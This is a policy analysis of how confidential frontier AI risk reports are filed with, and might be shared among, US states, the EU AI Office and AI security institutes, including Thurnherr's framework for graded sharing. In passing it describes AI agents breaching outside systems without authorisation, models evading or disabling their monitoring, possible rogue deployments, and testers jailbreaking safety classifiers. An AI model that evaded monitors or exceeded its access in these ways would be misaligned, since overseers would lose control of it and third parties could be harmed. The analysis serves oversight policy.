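# Sharing confidential frontier AI reports between agencies and across borders

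## What developers report in confidence, and to whom

A small number of companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Laws in the European Union and three US states require, or will soon require, these companies to give public authorities information about their models' risks. The companies publish some of this information and file the rest in confidential reports, which public bodies receive on terms that restrict who else may see them. Government institutes that test advanced models receive further material, usually because a developer agreed to provide it.

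Confidential information about one AI company can be spread across six offices, none of which has all of it. Suppose a company operates in California, New York and Illinois, sells older models in Europe, and is using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor. During 2027, California's emergency office, New York's financial regulator and Illinois's emergency management agency will each receive a summary of how the company assesses the catastrophic risks of this internal work, possibly on different schedules. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, will hold detailed reports on the older models but perhaps nothing comparable on the new one. A British testing institute may have tested the safeguards. If an employee has raised an alarm, California's attorney general may have the warning. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in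 SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that company incident reports go to the emergency office, while whistleblower reports of catastrophic risk go to the attorney general or a federal authority.

### Internal use

Internal use is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, including for research on new models, whether or not the company also releases it. Researchers define its scope differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a comparison of EU and US rules, counts only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that a company offers to customers and also runs on its own most sensitive work. It instead defines internal use by task, covering AI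 research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluation, safety research and the upkeep of core infrastructure.

The wider reading suits this subject better because, under the narrow one, a model would leave the category on the day it was released, even if the company's own engineers kept using a version with fewer safeguards.

California's SB 53, the first of the state laws, uses the phrase "internal use" without defining it. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Third-party access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A model that only employees and outside testers have used has therefore not been deployed, and its developer does not yet have to publish the transparency report that the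 law requires when a model is deployed.

That is one reason outsiders see little of internal use, and Kwon and Casper give a more general one. Users complain about a released model, researchers and competitors study it, and journalists write about it. Nobody outside the company can do this for a model that stays inside it, so a regulator cannot independently work out which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The internal version may also be more hazardous. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can read a company's code or launch training runs.

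Outsiders who get access usually get it by invitation. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The channels

The three state laws cover the same companies and define them in nearly the same words. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must periodically send the state an internal-use summary, which summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion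 in damage, because a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents. Most kinds of incident in the definition involve actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) or after the developer loses control of the model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, so that authority may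 also hold a file on the incident.

An earlier version of California's bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of models they use internally. Amendments replaced this with a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The office now takes both kinds of report through a secure portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The California duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the lawyers Gray and Noveroske.

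New York follows a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) directs both documents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

The duties in Illinois's law start in two stages. Two law-firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, agree that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that some obligations start on 1 January 2028. The later obligations are the published safety framework and the annual independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate date for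 internal-use summaries or incident reports, so those begin with the Act in 2027. For a year, Illinois will therefore collect summaries of risk assessments before its own law requires anyone to have a framework for making them, although companies subject to California's law should already have one.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Kwon and Casper, and a Code of Practice sets out how its signatories can meet them. For a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report (model report) when it places the model on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that the report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report can therefore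 cover internal use. For a model that the developer keeps in-house, though, Kwon and Casper find that the main document is the developer's general safety framework, which is much less specific. Developers must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life.

AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually by agreement with developers and without regulatory powers. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters meant to catch harmful requests and answers. The government testers found several ways to bypass the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. After such testing, an institute holds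 both its own results and whatever the developer supplied, which complicates any later question about whose information it is.

| Recipient | Document | Basis | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; incident report within 15 days | Legal duty | 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Gray and Noveroske |
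| New York Department of Financial Services (new office) | Internal-use summary, every three months or on a schedule the office accepts; incident report within 72 hours | Legal duty | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Internal-use summary, every three months or on a schedule the agency accepts; incident report within 72 hours, also to the attorney general | Legal duty | 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly; Morrison Foerster |
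| The same Illinois agency, and the attorney general | Redacted audit report, which the developer also publishes | Legal duty | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Office | Model report when the model goes on the market; serious incident reports | Legal duty, which signatories meet through the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 | Kwon and Casper |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | No standing report; non-public access for testing, and the results | Agreement with the developer | No general start date | Charnock and colleagues |

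### Four kinds of restriction

The word "confidential" covers at least four different restrictions, and a report may be subject to one of them without the others.

All three state laws exempt both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, so an agency can refuse to give them to a journalist or a competitor. These public-records exemptions do not by themselves forbid the agency to share the documents with another agency.

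Under a need-to-know limit, only personnel who need a report for a specific task may see it. California and Illinois have this rule for reports about internal use, and New York has a looser version that admits personnel "authorized to know". The limit can exclude colleagues within the same agency. California's text doesn't specify whose personnel may qualify, so it is unclear whether an official elsewhere in government who needs a report may see it.

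A purpose limit restricts how an authority may use a report it already has. For example, an agency that collected a report to judge catastrophic risk could not use it to build a consumer-protection case. The limit might also bind a second agency that had lawfully received a copy. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain no express purpose limit.

Originator consent lets the party that supplied information veto any further sharing of it. It fits voluntary channels best, since a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to cooperate. More than one party's consent can be required. If a British institute passes a developer's material to an American one, the American institute may need permission from both the developer and the British institute before sharing it further. Illinois has a similar restriction in its statutory audit rules, which let a developer forbid its auditor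 to copy documents or take notes, and require the auditor to read them on the premises. These terms bind the auditor, a private party, and not the state agency, but an auditor without copies or notes has little to pass on even if the law permits sharing.

In New York, the same section of the law exempts a developer's report from public disclosure and allows it to be shared with other agencies. Suppose that in April 2027 a developer files a summary admitting that an internal model has repeatedly got round its monitoring. The office in the Department of Financial Services may send that summary to other governmental entities, and the law directs it to consider the state attorney general in particular. A newspaper that asks the attorney general for the copy can expect a refusal, because the exemption covers the summary there as well.

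If the developer files the same summary in California, the Office of Emergency Services is in a more awkward position, because the Act neither expressly forbids it to pass the summary on nor authorises it to do so. The Act's sharing provision, which expressly permits an authority to pass confidential information to named recipients, covers incident reports and reports from certain employees but does not mention internal-use summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but that the state may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. One lawyer might advise that the provision leaves out summaries on purpose, another that agencies may cooperate unless a statute stops them. A careful official who hears both may well decide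 not to share the summary. That would matter because LawAI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

### The question in dispute

Each authority therefore sees only part of what companies do with their internal models. This may be because of limits on onward sharing (passing a confidential report, or its contents, from the authority that received it to another). It may instead be because of what the laws require companies to write down, when they require it, or agencies not using the powers they have to share. These causes call for different remedies. Better sharing clauses would do little if companies don't have to file a report in the first place.

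There are four competing views on how widely to share these reports. Some would keep each report with the authority that received it, because each extra copy could leak trade secrets or security details, and a company that expects leaks will write less. Advocates of full sharing argue that no authority can judge a company's internal use from one file out of six. Others would share by sensitivity, giving many authorities broad summaries and a few the technical detail, much as Charnock and colleagues propose dividing information between the public and regulators. Some, drawing on the gaps that Kwon and Casper identify, would first improve what companies report, because the California and New York summaries need not include the underlying evaluation data and neither state can check them independently.

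## The case for keeping a report with the authority that received it

Companies and trade associations that want confidential reports to stay with the authority that received them usually start with doubts about that authority itself. Jordan Heiber of the US Chamber of Commerce complained that a draft of the EU Code of Practice set no robust security measures for the AI Office, which would store highly sensitive data. He also feared that companies might have to reveal trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe (2024), a technology trade association, said the Code's second draft would "introduce measures that directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". Even after the final Code, Google worried that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage model development in Europe, and CCIA Europe (2026) has since asked the European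 Commission to better protect models' integrity and security in its rules for evaluating them.

These complaints are about what companies must hand over or publish. They also apply to onward sharing, since a company that doubts one office can protect its file will like it even less when copies go to offices it has never dealt with. Opposition to California's SB 53 is weaker evidence of concern about sharing, because a group can oppose a reporting duty without having a view on which agencies should see the reports. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, opposed the bill, and so did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

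An authority that withholds a report today can still share it next week, but it can't undo a theft. When officials are unsure whether a colleague elsewhere needs the report, waiting therefore seems safer, unless the danger the report describes arrives first. This argument does not depend on distrusting any particular official.

### More copies, more chances of theft

Suppose that every office holding a copy has the same chance, *p*, of losing it to a thief in a given year, and that one office's luck has no bearing on another's. Each office keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* offices do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them loses the report is

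1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly risk of a leak is 2% with one office, 11.4% with six and 45% with thirty, roughly the number involved in circulating the report to every EU member state. Six offices that each keep a copy for five years also run a 45% risk over that period, so deleting copies early can help as much as sending fewer of them. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) favours sharing some kinds of information among AI security institutes, but accepts that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

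Some offices are less secure than others. Six careful offices, each with a 1% risk of a leak, have a combined risk of 5.9%. One such office and one careless office with a 10% risk have a combined risk of 10.9%. An authority deciding whether to share a report should therefore worry less about the number of recipients than about the least secure one.

The risks are also not independent. In January 2024 intruders used flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software to compromise two separate systems at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to correspondence that Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached to a letter to the agency. If offices run the same software and tend to be breached together, the formula overstates the chance that at least one of them is breached. In the extreme case, where either all six are breached or none is, six copies are no riskier than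 one. But connections between offices can also raise *p* itself, because an intruder who controls one official's mailbox can write to the next office as a trusted colleague.

The formula also omits the copy on the developer's own servers. Developers are targets too, and the report can be stolen from them. Even if each report stays where it was filed, *n* is still greater than one when three states each require a summary from the same company.

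### When regulators lost files

How large *p* really is depends on how well public bodies guard what companies give them, and some have guarded it badly.

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told Pfizer and BioNTech that intruders had accessed documents from the companies' application for a COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech stressed in its *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) that the documents were on EMA's server and that neither company's systems had been breached. Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021) reported that Moderna also acknowledged that the intruders had accessed documents about its vaccine. EMA traced the breach to a single IT application. According to SecurityWeek, the agency's head said that the attack had lasted about two weeks and would not delay the vaccines. Two vaccines received EU authorisation around the turn of the year.

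The intruders then put some of the material online, including internal emails from November about the evaluation of the vaccines. EMA found that the intruders had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A thief could also alter and publish a report on an AI model, and the developer or the authority could correct a forged passage only by revealing the original text.

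In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file disclosures with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He copied test files, which companies could choose to send before an official filing to check that the system would accept it. Some of these files contained real, unpublished earnings. The SEC (2019) charged nine defendants, alleging that traders who received the files traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. Two of the traders, and a company that one of them controlled, later settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020). In *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, the SEC's chairman, Clayton (2019), said that he had learned of the 2016 intrusion only in August 2017 and that "no system can be entirely safe from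 a cyber intrusion."

One of the two CISA systems compromised in January 2024 was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants had used to send the agency assessments of their own vulnerabilities, along with security plans that could list alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls. It is the closest of these cases to AI reporting because its files described defences. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a program on the Ivanti device that could run commands and write files, and returned to it several times over two days. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that any data had left the system.

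The Department of Homeland Security was less reassuring in its notice to Congress, which Grassley attached. The department said the old system gave investigators so little visibility that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The system held personal data on 506,191 people whom plants had submitted for terrorism vetting. CISA took the system offline, notified the plants and offered identity protection to the people affected. But it had never had authority to collect their addresses, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning. The intrusion began four days after CISA ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti product.

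In all three cases the intruder broke into the authority with which the companies had filed, so a ban on onward sharing would have prevented none of them. The cases also can't be used to estimate *p*, because they were selected for having gone wrong and nobody has compared them with the regulators that kept their files safe. They do show that a capable agency can lose sensitive files and then be unable to say what it has lost. Anyone deciding whether to add a sixth recipient therefore has reason to examine that recipient's systems closely.

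The SEC responded by holding less data. In 2018 it stopped requiring social security numbers and dates of birth on certain forms. Its *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-Port* (2019) let investment funds send their monthly portfolio data up to 60 days after the end of the quarter, instead of the earlier 30 days after the end of each month. The funds still had to have the data ready within 30 days of each month's end and provide it promptly if the SEC asked. ICI (2019), the funds' trade association, welcomed the change as a sensible way to lower the security risk.

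An AI authority could copy part of this by taking a short summary and leaving the technical detail with the developer until it has a reason to ask for it. The delay would work less well for AI reports, because a description of a company's monitoring remains useful to an attacker for as long as the company uses that monitoring, while information about a fund's holdings is out of date within weeks.

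### What a stolen report would give away

The passages a supervisor most needs are often the most useful to an attacker. To judge whether a company controls an internal model, an official has to know how the monitoring works, how staff tested it and where it failed. An attacker who has the same pages can skip much of the trial and error. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more, but they accept that details of monitoring systems, tests of those systems and anti-theft measures could all expose weaknesses. They also say that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, might use such details to get round its safeguards.

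Thurnherr raises the same worry about the security institutes' files. Testing whether a model can do something dangerous often requires special techniques to draw out the ability, and someone with bad intentions could use those techniques as well as the results. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could show a thief how to reach a model's weights.

Rivals could also use a report to learn about a company's methods and plans. A company that uses models to automate its research might have to tell an authority which steps of training the models handle, how long they work without supervision and how much computing power the company gives them. Charnock and colleagues note that such details could reveal private working methods, or a new training run long before the model's release. They add that learning a company had shifted a large amount of computing power to internal research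 could push competitors to speed up their own. Even a report purely about safety may help a rival because, as Thurnherr points out, research that makes a system safer also tends to make it more reliable. The software association SIIA warned the AI Office more generally that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security vulnerabilities.

Redaction can address much of this concern. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A description of alignment practices will generally not show anyone where to attack, so an authority could share it more freely. An authority can also give computing figures in rounded or relative form, and send the most sensitive documents through the encrypted channels that auditors already use.

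Sharing redacted copies instead of full ones could greatly reduce the expected harm from theft. Suppose the theft of a full report does 100 units of harm, the theft of a redacted one does 10, and each copy still has a 2% chance of being stolen each year. One full copy then carries an expected harm of 2 units a year. Adding five full copies raises this to 11.4, while adding five redacted copies raises it only to 2.9. The 10 is a guess, and most of the benefit disappears if a clever reader can work out the weakness from the redacted report.

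Redaction also makes a report less useful to the recipient. An authority that reads only "the company found a weakness in its monitoring and fixed it" cannot tell whether other developers in its territory have the same weakness. The secrecy argument is therefore stronger against sending whole files by default than against sending a particular detail to an authority with a particular use for it. The argument is also stronger for documents that contain more information a thief could use. A model report filed with the AI Office, or an institute's record of how its testers beat a classifier, probably contains far more of this than a state's internal-use summary does.

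### Frankness

The third worry is that developers may write less candidly if their reports can be shared. A drafter may describe a failure plainly when the only readers are a few specialists in one office. If the report may also go to a prosecutor, a foreign government and a legislative committee, the company's lawyers will review each sentence with those readers in mind. The first authority will then receive the same cautious version, so sharing could leave it knowing less than it otherwise would.

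Reporting to the AI security institutes is voluntary, and Thurnherr warns that companies may respond to careless sharing by withholding information. She says this would hurt most where an institute has no power to demand the information or does not know what to ask for. She adds that the need to keep companies cooperative may shrink if the British and American institutes gain stronger powers to compel disclosure.

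A developer covered by the state laws must send its internal-use summary, but it can still write a vague one. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. A developer might draft a summary that gives the share of test runs in which a model got past its monitor, then replace that figure with a statement that monitoring "performed well overall, with some exceptions". The final version might well satisfy the statute, and an official who had never seen the draft would have trouble knowing what was missing.

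Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since their reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. This offers some protection against lies but less against vagueness, because a statement without numbers is hard to prove false. They also describe a subtler risk, taken from METR, that a company under pressure to publish may avoid examining its own practices closely so that it has nothing unfavourable to disclose. Sharing a report between agencies would presumably create less of that pressure than publishing it.

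People who draft these reports are cautious partly because they fear that a regulator will act on a damaging admission. A secure channel keeps the admission from the public but cannot prevent this. The fear grows when the report will next go to an attorney general. Keeping the report in one office would ease this fear, but so would limiting what the second office could use it for, and that office would still have the information.

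There is little direct evidence on any of this. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Homewood and others for the claim that confidential reviews make developers less averse to scrutiny and more open. That claim compares confidential review with public exposure, and public exposure is a much bigger step than sending a confidential file from one agency to another.

The closest real case is from banking. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), which supervises the largest US banks, notified Congress that intruders had accessed its emails and attachments. According to S&P Global, the intrusion lasted from May 2023 to February 2025. Banks regularly sent the OCC reports on their cybersecurity and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that JPMorgan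 Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. A former OCC enforcement lawyer called this a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine banks. Citigroup, which was under a consent order and tighter oversight than its peers, did not reduce what it shared.

Companies with a legal duty to cooperate scaled back their information sharing when they lost confidence in a regulator's security, but the one under the most legal pressure did not. This fits the idea that compulsion limits withholding, although one bank is weak evidence. The banks were also reacting to an actual theft from the regulator they reported to. The episode doesn't show how they would have behaved if the OCC had only planned to share their files with another agency, or whether they wrote less frankly afterwards.

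The banks also changed how they sent information more than what they sent. S&P Global mentions paper and flash drives as slower substitutes, and the OCC said its examiners inside the banks could still see what they needed. California and New York have no examiners inside AI companies, so if a developer's summaries became vaguer, neither state could use examiners to find out what the company had left out.

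## The case for sharing, in full or by level of sensitivity

An authority with no examiners inside a company can still learn something about what the company's report to it leaves out by reading what the company told another authority. This is the simplest argument for onward sharing, and it applies even if the company has been truthful with everyone.

Two agencies can each miss a risk that their reports would reveal together. Suppose a developer lets an unreleased model change the code of its training systems. In its internal-use summary for California, the developer writes that the model works for up to two days without supervision and that a second model checks every change before it takes effect, which reassures the official who reads it. The developer also sells the second model in Europe, so the AI Office has a model report on it. That report includes a test in which the model, acting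 as a code checker, missed three in ten acts of sabotage that staff had planted. The official in Brussels isn't alarmed, since few customers would rely on the model for that job. An official with both documents would see that the developer relies on this error-prone checker alone to review the changes made by an unsupervised model.

The example is invented, but files could easily be split this way because the EU and the states ask for different documents. Neither official made a mistake or had any reason to ask for the other's file.

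Comparison might also make companies report more consistently. A developer that expects two offices to compare its reports takes a risk if it calls the same monitoring system "experimental" in one and "robust" in the other. It could respond by being equally vague in both, so comparison would only partly address the worry about candour.

### Patterns across companies

Comparing files from different companies can reveal a shared problem. Suppose each of five developers has a one-in-ten chance each quarter of catching a model switching off its own monitoring, and these episodes are unrelated. An official who finds one episode in one company's file learns little, because each company would have one every two or three years on average. The chance that at least three of the five have one in the same quarter is about 0.9%. An official who saw that would have good reason to look for a common cause,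 such as a training method those companies had all adopted.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), treats serious misalignment in any company's frontier model as evidence of how hard alignment is in general, and so as relevant to every other company's claim that its own models are safe.

This argument is weaker for sharing between US states. All three states will receive summaries from the same large developers, so California could make the comparison from its own files if it had the staff. The argument is stronger for AI security institutes, because a developer can choose which of them to work with, and for the many countries that receive nothing.

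The closest thing to such a pool so far came from outside government. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to shut down.

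The pilot shows that one reader can draw a useful conclusion from several companies' confidential information, and that the companies will sometimes allow it. But the terms were generous to the companies. Each could withdraw silently before approving the release of any of its non-public information, and each could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which a regulator would want. Companies might share much less with a reader that could fine them.

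### Expertise, duplication and warnings

The office that receives a report may not be the one best able to understand it. An emergency office might have nobody who can tell a good test of a monitoring system from a poor one, while a security institute employs people who run such tests. Before the international network of security institutes first met in November 2024, the policy organisation The Future Society published an article, *Safer together*, which recommends that institutes specialise and draw on each other's work. It also proposes that they recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer does not have to repeat the same test in every country.

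Companies would gain from that too. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, observe that a network can lighten the burden on companies by centralising information exchange, although it also exposes proprietary information to more people. But agencies don't always need to share anything to avoid duplicate demands. Delaney and colleagues offer a single format for internal-use reports that would suit California, New York and the EU, so a company could write one report and file it in all three.

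Some duplication is also worth keeping. If every institute relies on one country's flawed test, they will all make the same mistake. Thurnherr calls this danger a research "monoculture". *Safer together* adds that institutes that depend heavily on a partner could suffer if diplomatic tensions end the cooperation.

The most urgent reason to share is to warn others. If a developer tells one authority that its agents have broken into computers in another country, that country needs to know quickly, and it may have no reporting law of its own. In October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies for immediate details of incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He spoke after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian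 government health portal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator and make companies report hacks.

Shanmugam was asking companies to tell governments, which is different from asking governments to tell each other. Sharing between governments matters more when a company has told one authority but not another. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, gives a possible case. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, while California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An authority in California's position could learn the details from a counterpart abroad even though its own law did not require the company to report them.

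A useful warning can also be short. The exposed country needs to know which system the agents reached, and when and how they reached it, but it usually does not need a description of the model.

### How far advocates would go

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international organisation based in Beijing, calls for coordinated reporting so that "individual findings become lessons for protection across platforms, sectors and regions". Of the 24 countries it reviewed using public information, 14 had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and aligning standards. Only seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. These counts leave out arrangements that governments keep secret, and the report warns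 against applying the results to countries outside the sample. Still, governments seem to find it easier to join a forum than to exchange information routinely.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) want institutes to share some test results so that all of them can be "well-informed even if only some of them have access to models". They think the network might eventually have a central clearing house, with secure channels like those national financial intelligence units use to exchange information.

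Full sharing is best understood as a default under which an authority would need a reason to withhold a report, because none of these writers asks for every authority to receive every page. Adan and colleagues accept that companies may be less willing to volunteer models for testing if the results will be shared, and that governments may hold back results that relate to national security. Most published proposals call for more selective sharing.

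### Thurnherr's two tests

The most developed argument for sharing is in Thurnherr's 2025 paper on what the British and American institutes should share with the international network. She begins with the benefits to the two institutes. Sharing could build agreement on standards, which would make it harder for developers to move to the country with the weakest rules. It could also earn the trust of countries that have no frontier companies and must rely on those that do, and help other institutes contribute to research sooner.

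If a piece of information would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it could include sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security, including through misuse. The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear.

If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer", and the institutes should share it with the network by default. If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, it is a "Gray Area", and the institute decides case by case according to its country's priorities. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, which the institute should keep from the network for now but might still share bilaterally with a trusted ally.

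The No Brainers category includes evaluation standards (such as which models to test and how), definitions of an AI incident, and software for running tests. Proprietary model details, including weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets, are in the High Trust category.

Test results are High Trust until the model is released, because a leak could help commercial competitors or rival states and damage the institute's relationship with the developer. After release, the same results move to the Gray Area, because the developer has less to lose but may still object to the institute passing on detailed findings. Results of tests carried out after release are also in the Gray Area.

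Reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies are High Trust, although Thurnherr allows that a less detailed version could go to the network.

Some of these placements are debatable. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the Gray Area, although she warns that they could aid misuse, which seems to make the answer to her second test yes. Adan and colleagues are stricter about methods for evaluating national security risks. They think it might be best for institutes to share these only with partners that already exchange intelligence and have suitable security.

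### Applying the tests to a quarterly summary

Thurnherr wrote before the first internal-use summaries were due, and she does not place them in any tier. She puts the closest item on her list, "AI risk estimates", in the Gray Area, but she means forecasts about future models and their possible risks. A company's assessment of a model it is already using is more specific and probably more sensitive.

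The placements in the table below are extrapolated from her tests and are not her own findings. They assume a fairly detailed summary that covers the kinds of information Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Passage in the summary | Sensitive or proprietary? | Could a leak advance capabilities or misuse? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which catastrophic risks the company assesses, and which internal uses it forbids | No | No | Share by default |
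| General finding about the risk from a model already on sale | Unclear | No | Decide case by case |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Yes | Unclear | Keep from the network; perhaps share bilaterally |
| Research steps and computing power given to the model | Yes | Yes | Keep from the network; perhaps share bilaterally |
| How monitoring works, and where it has failed | Yes | Yes | Keep from the network; perhaps share bilaterally |

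If an authority treats the summary as a single document, one sensitive paragraph is enough to keep all of it from the network. The authority could instead ask developers to file in two parts, a general account that can circulate and an annex that the authority does not share. Delaney and colleagues recommend a similar split within a single filing. Developers would describe their defences against insiders, such as staff vetting and access controls, in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit those details.

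Passages about unreleased models can become less sensitive within weeks. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. A summary filed in late March would have described a model that was still secret but became public a fortnight later. An authority using these tests would therefore need to review its decisions regularly. If a company never releases or announces a model, passages about it could stay in the strictest tier indefinitely, even though outsiders know least about such models.

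The tests would also keep officials from sharing the two facts that were alarming together in the earlier example: how long the internal model worked unsupervised and how often its checker failed. Each official knew one of these facts and would circulate only a general statement that the company monitors its internal models. Bilateral sharing could bring the two facts together, but only if one official had some reason to contact the other.

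Authorities could reduce this problem by circulating indexes of their files, listing the company, models and topics each file covers. An official who saw the same code-checking model in two indexes would know whom to call. Even an index might reveal that an unannounced model exists, so the authorities would have to use code names or limit who could read the index.

A vague summary would pass both tests most easily. If a company writes only that its risks are "low and well managed", an authority can share that with anyone, but recipients will learn little from it.

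### Limits of the framework and later proposals

Thurnherr offers a conceptual framework and has no data on leaks, companies' reactions or what recipients did with shared information. The ratings are her own judgements about broad categories, which she wants later researchers to divide more finely.

She also wrote for institutes that depend on developers' goodwill, which explains much of her caution about proprietary material. California does not need goodwill to get internal-use summaries, because its law requires them. A leak could still hurt a company commercially, but California has less reason to withhold a summary for fear of losing the company's cooperation than an institute has to withhold a voluntary test result.

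Thurnherr's framework is based on the interests of Britain and the United States, which is a narrower aim than making everyone as safe as possible. A yes to any of its questions also outweighs the benefits of sharing, however large. For example, a detailed incident report about a weakness in software that a dozen governments use would fail the second test and stay out of the network, even if all of those governments were exposed. Her allowance for less detailed reports would probably cover a short warning, but the framework sets no threshold for how large a danger would justify sending more.

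The tests assess the information but not who would receive it. The network's 2025 meeting in Vancouver included representatives of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Commission enforces the EU AI Act against the same developers that work voluntarily with the British and American institutes. A company might accept researchers in Canada seeing its test results but object strongly to a regulator that can penalise it seeing them. Adan and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem by proposing tiers of membership, with full access only for countries that have an established institute and strong cybersecurity.

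Later proposals mostly refine the idea of graded sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests a central body through which organisations could exchange incident details after anonymising them, combining them or restricting access. The proposal is mainly about companies and their trusted peers, but authorities could use the same methods. For example, a notice that three of five developers had caught a model switching off its monitoring would alert every authority to the pattern without naming the developers.

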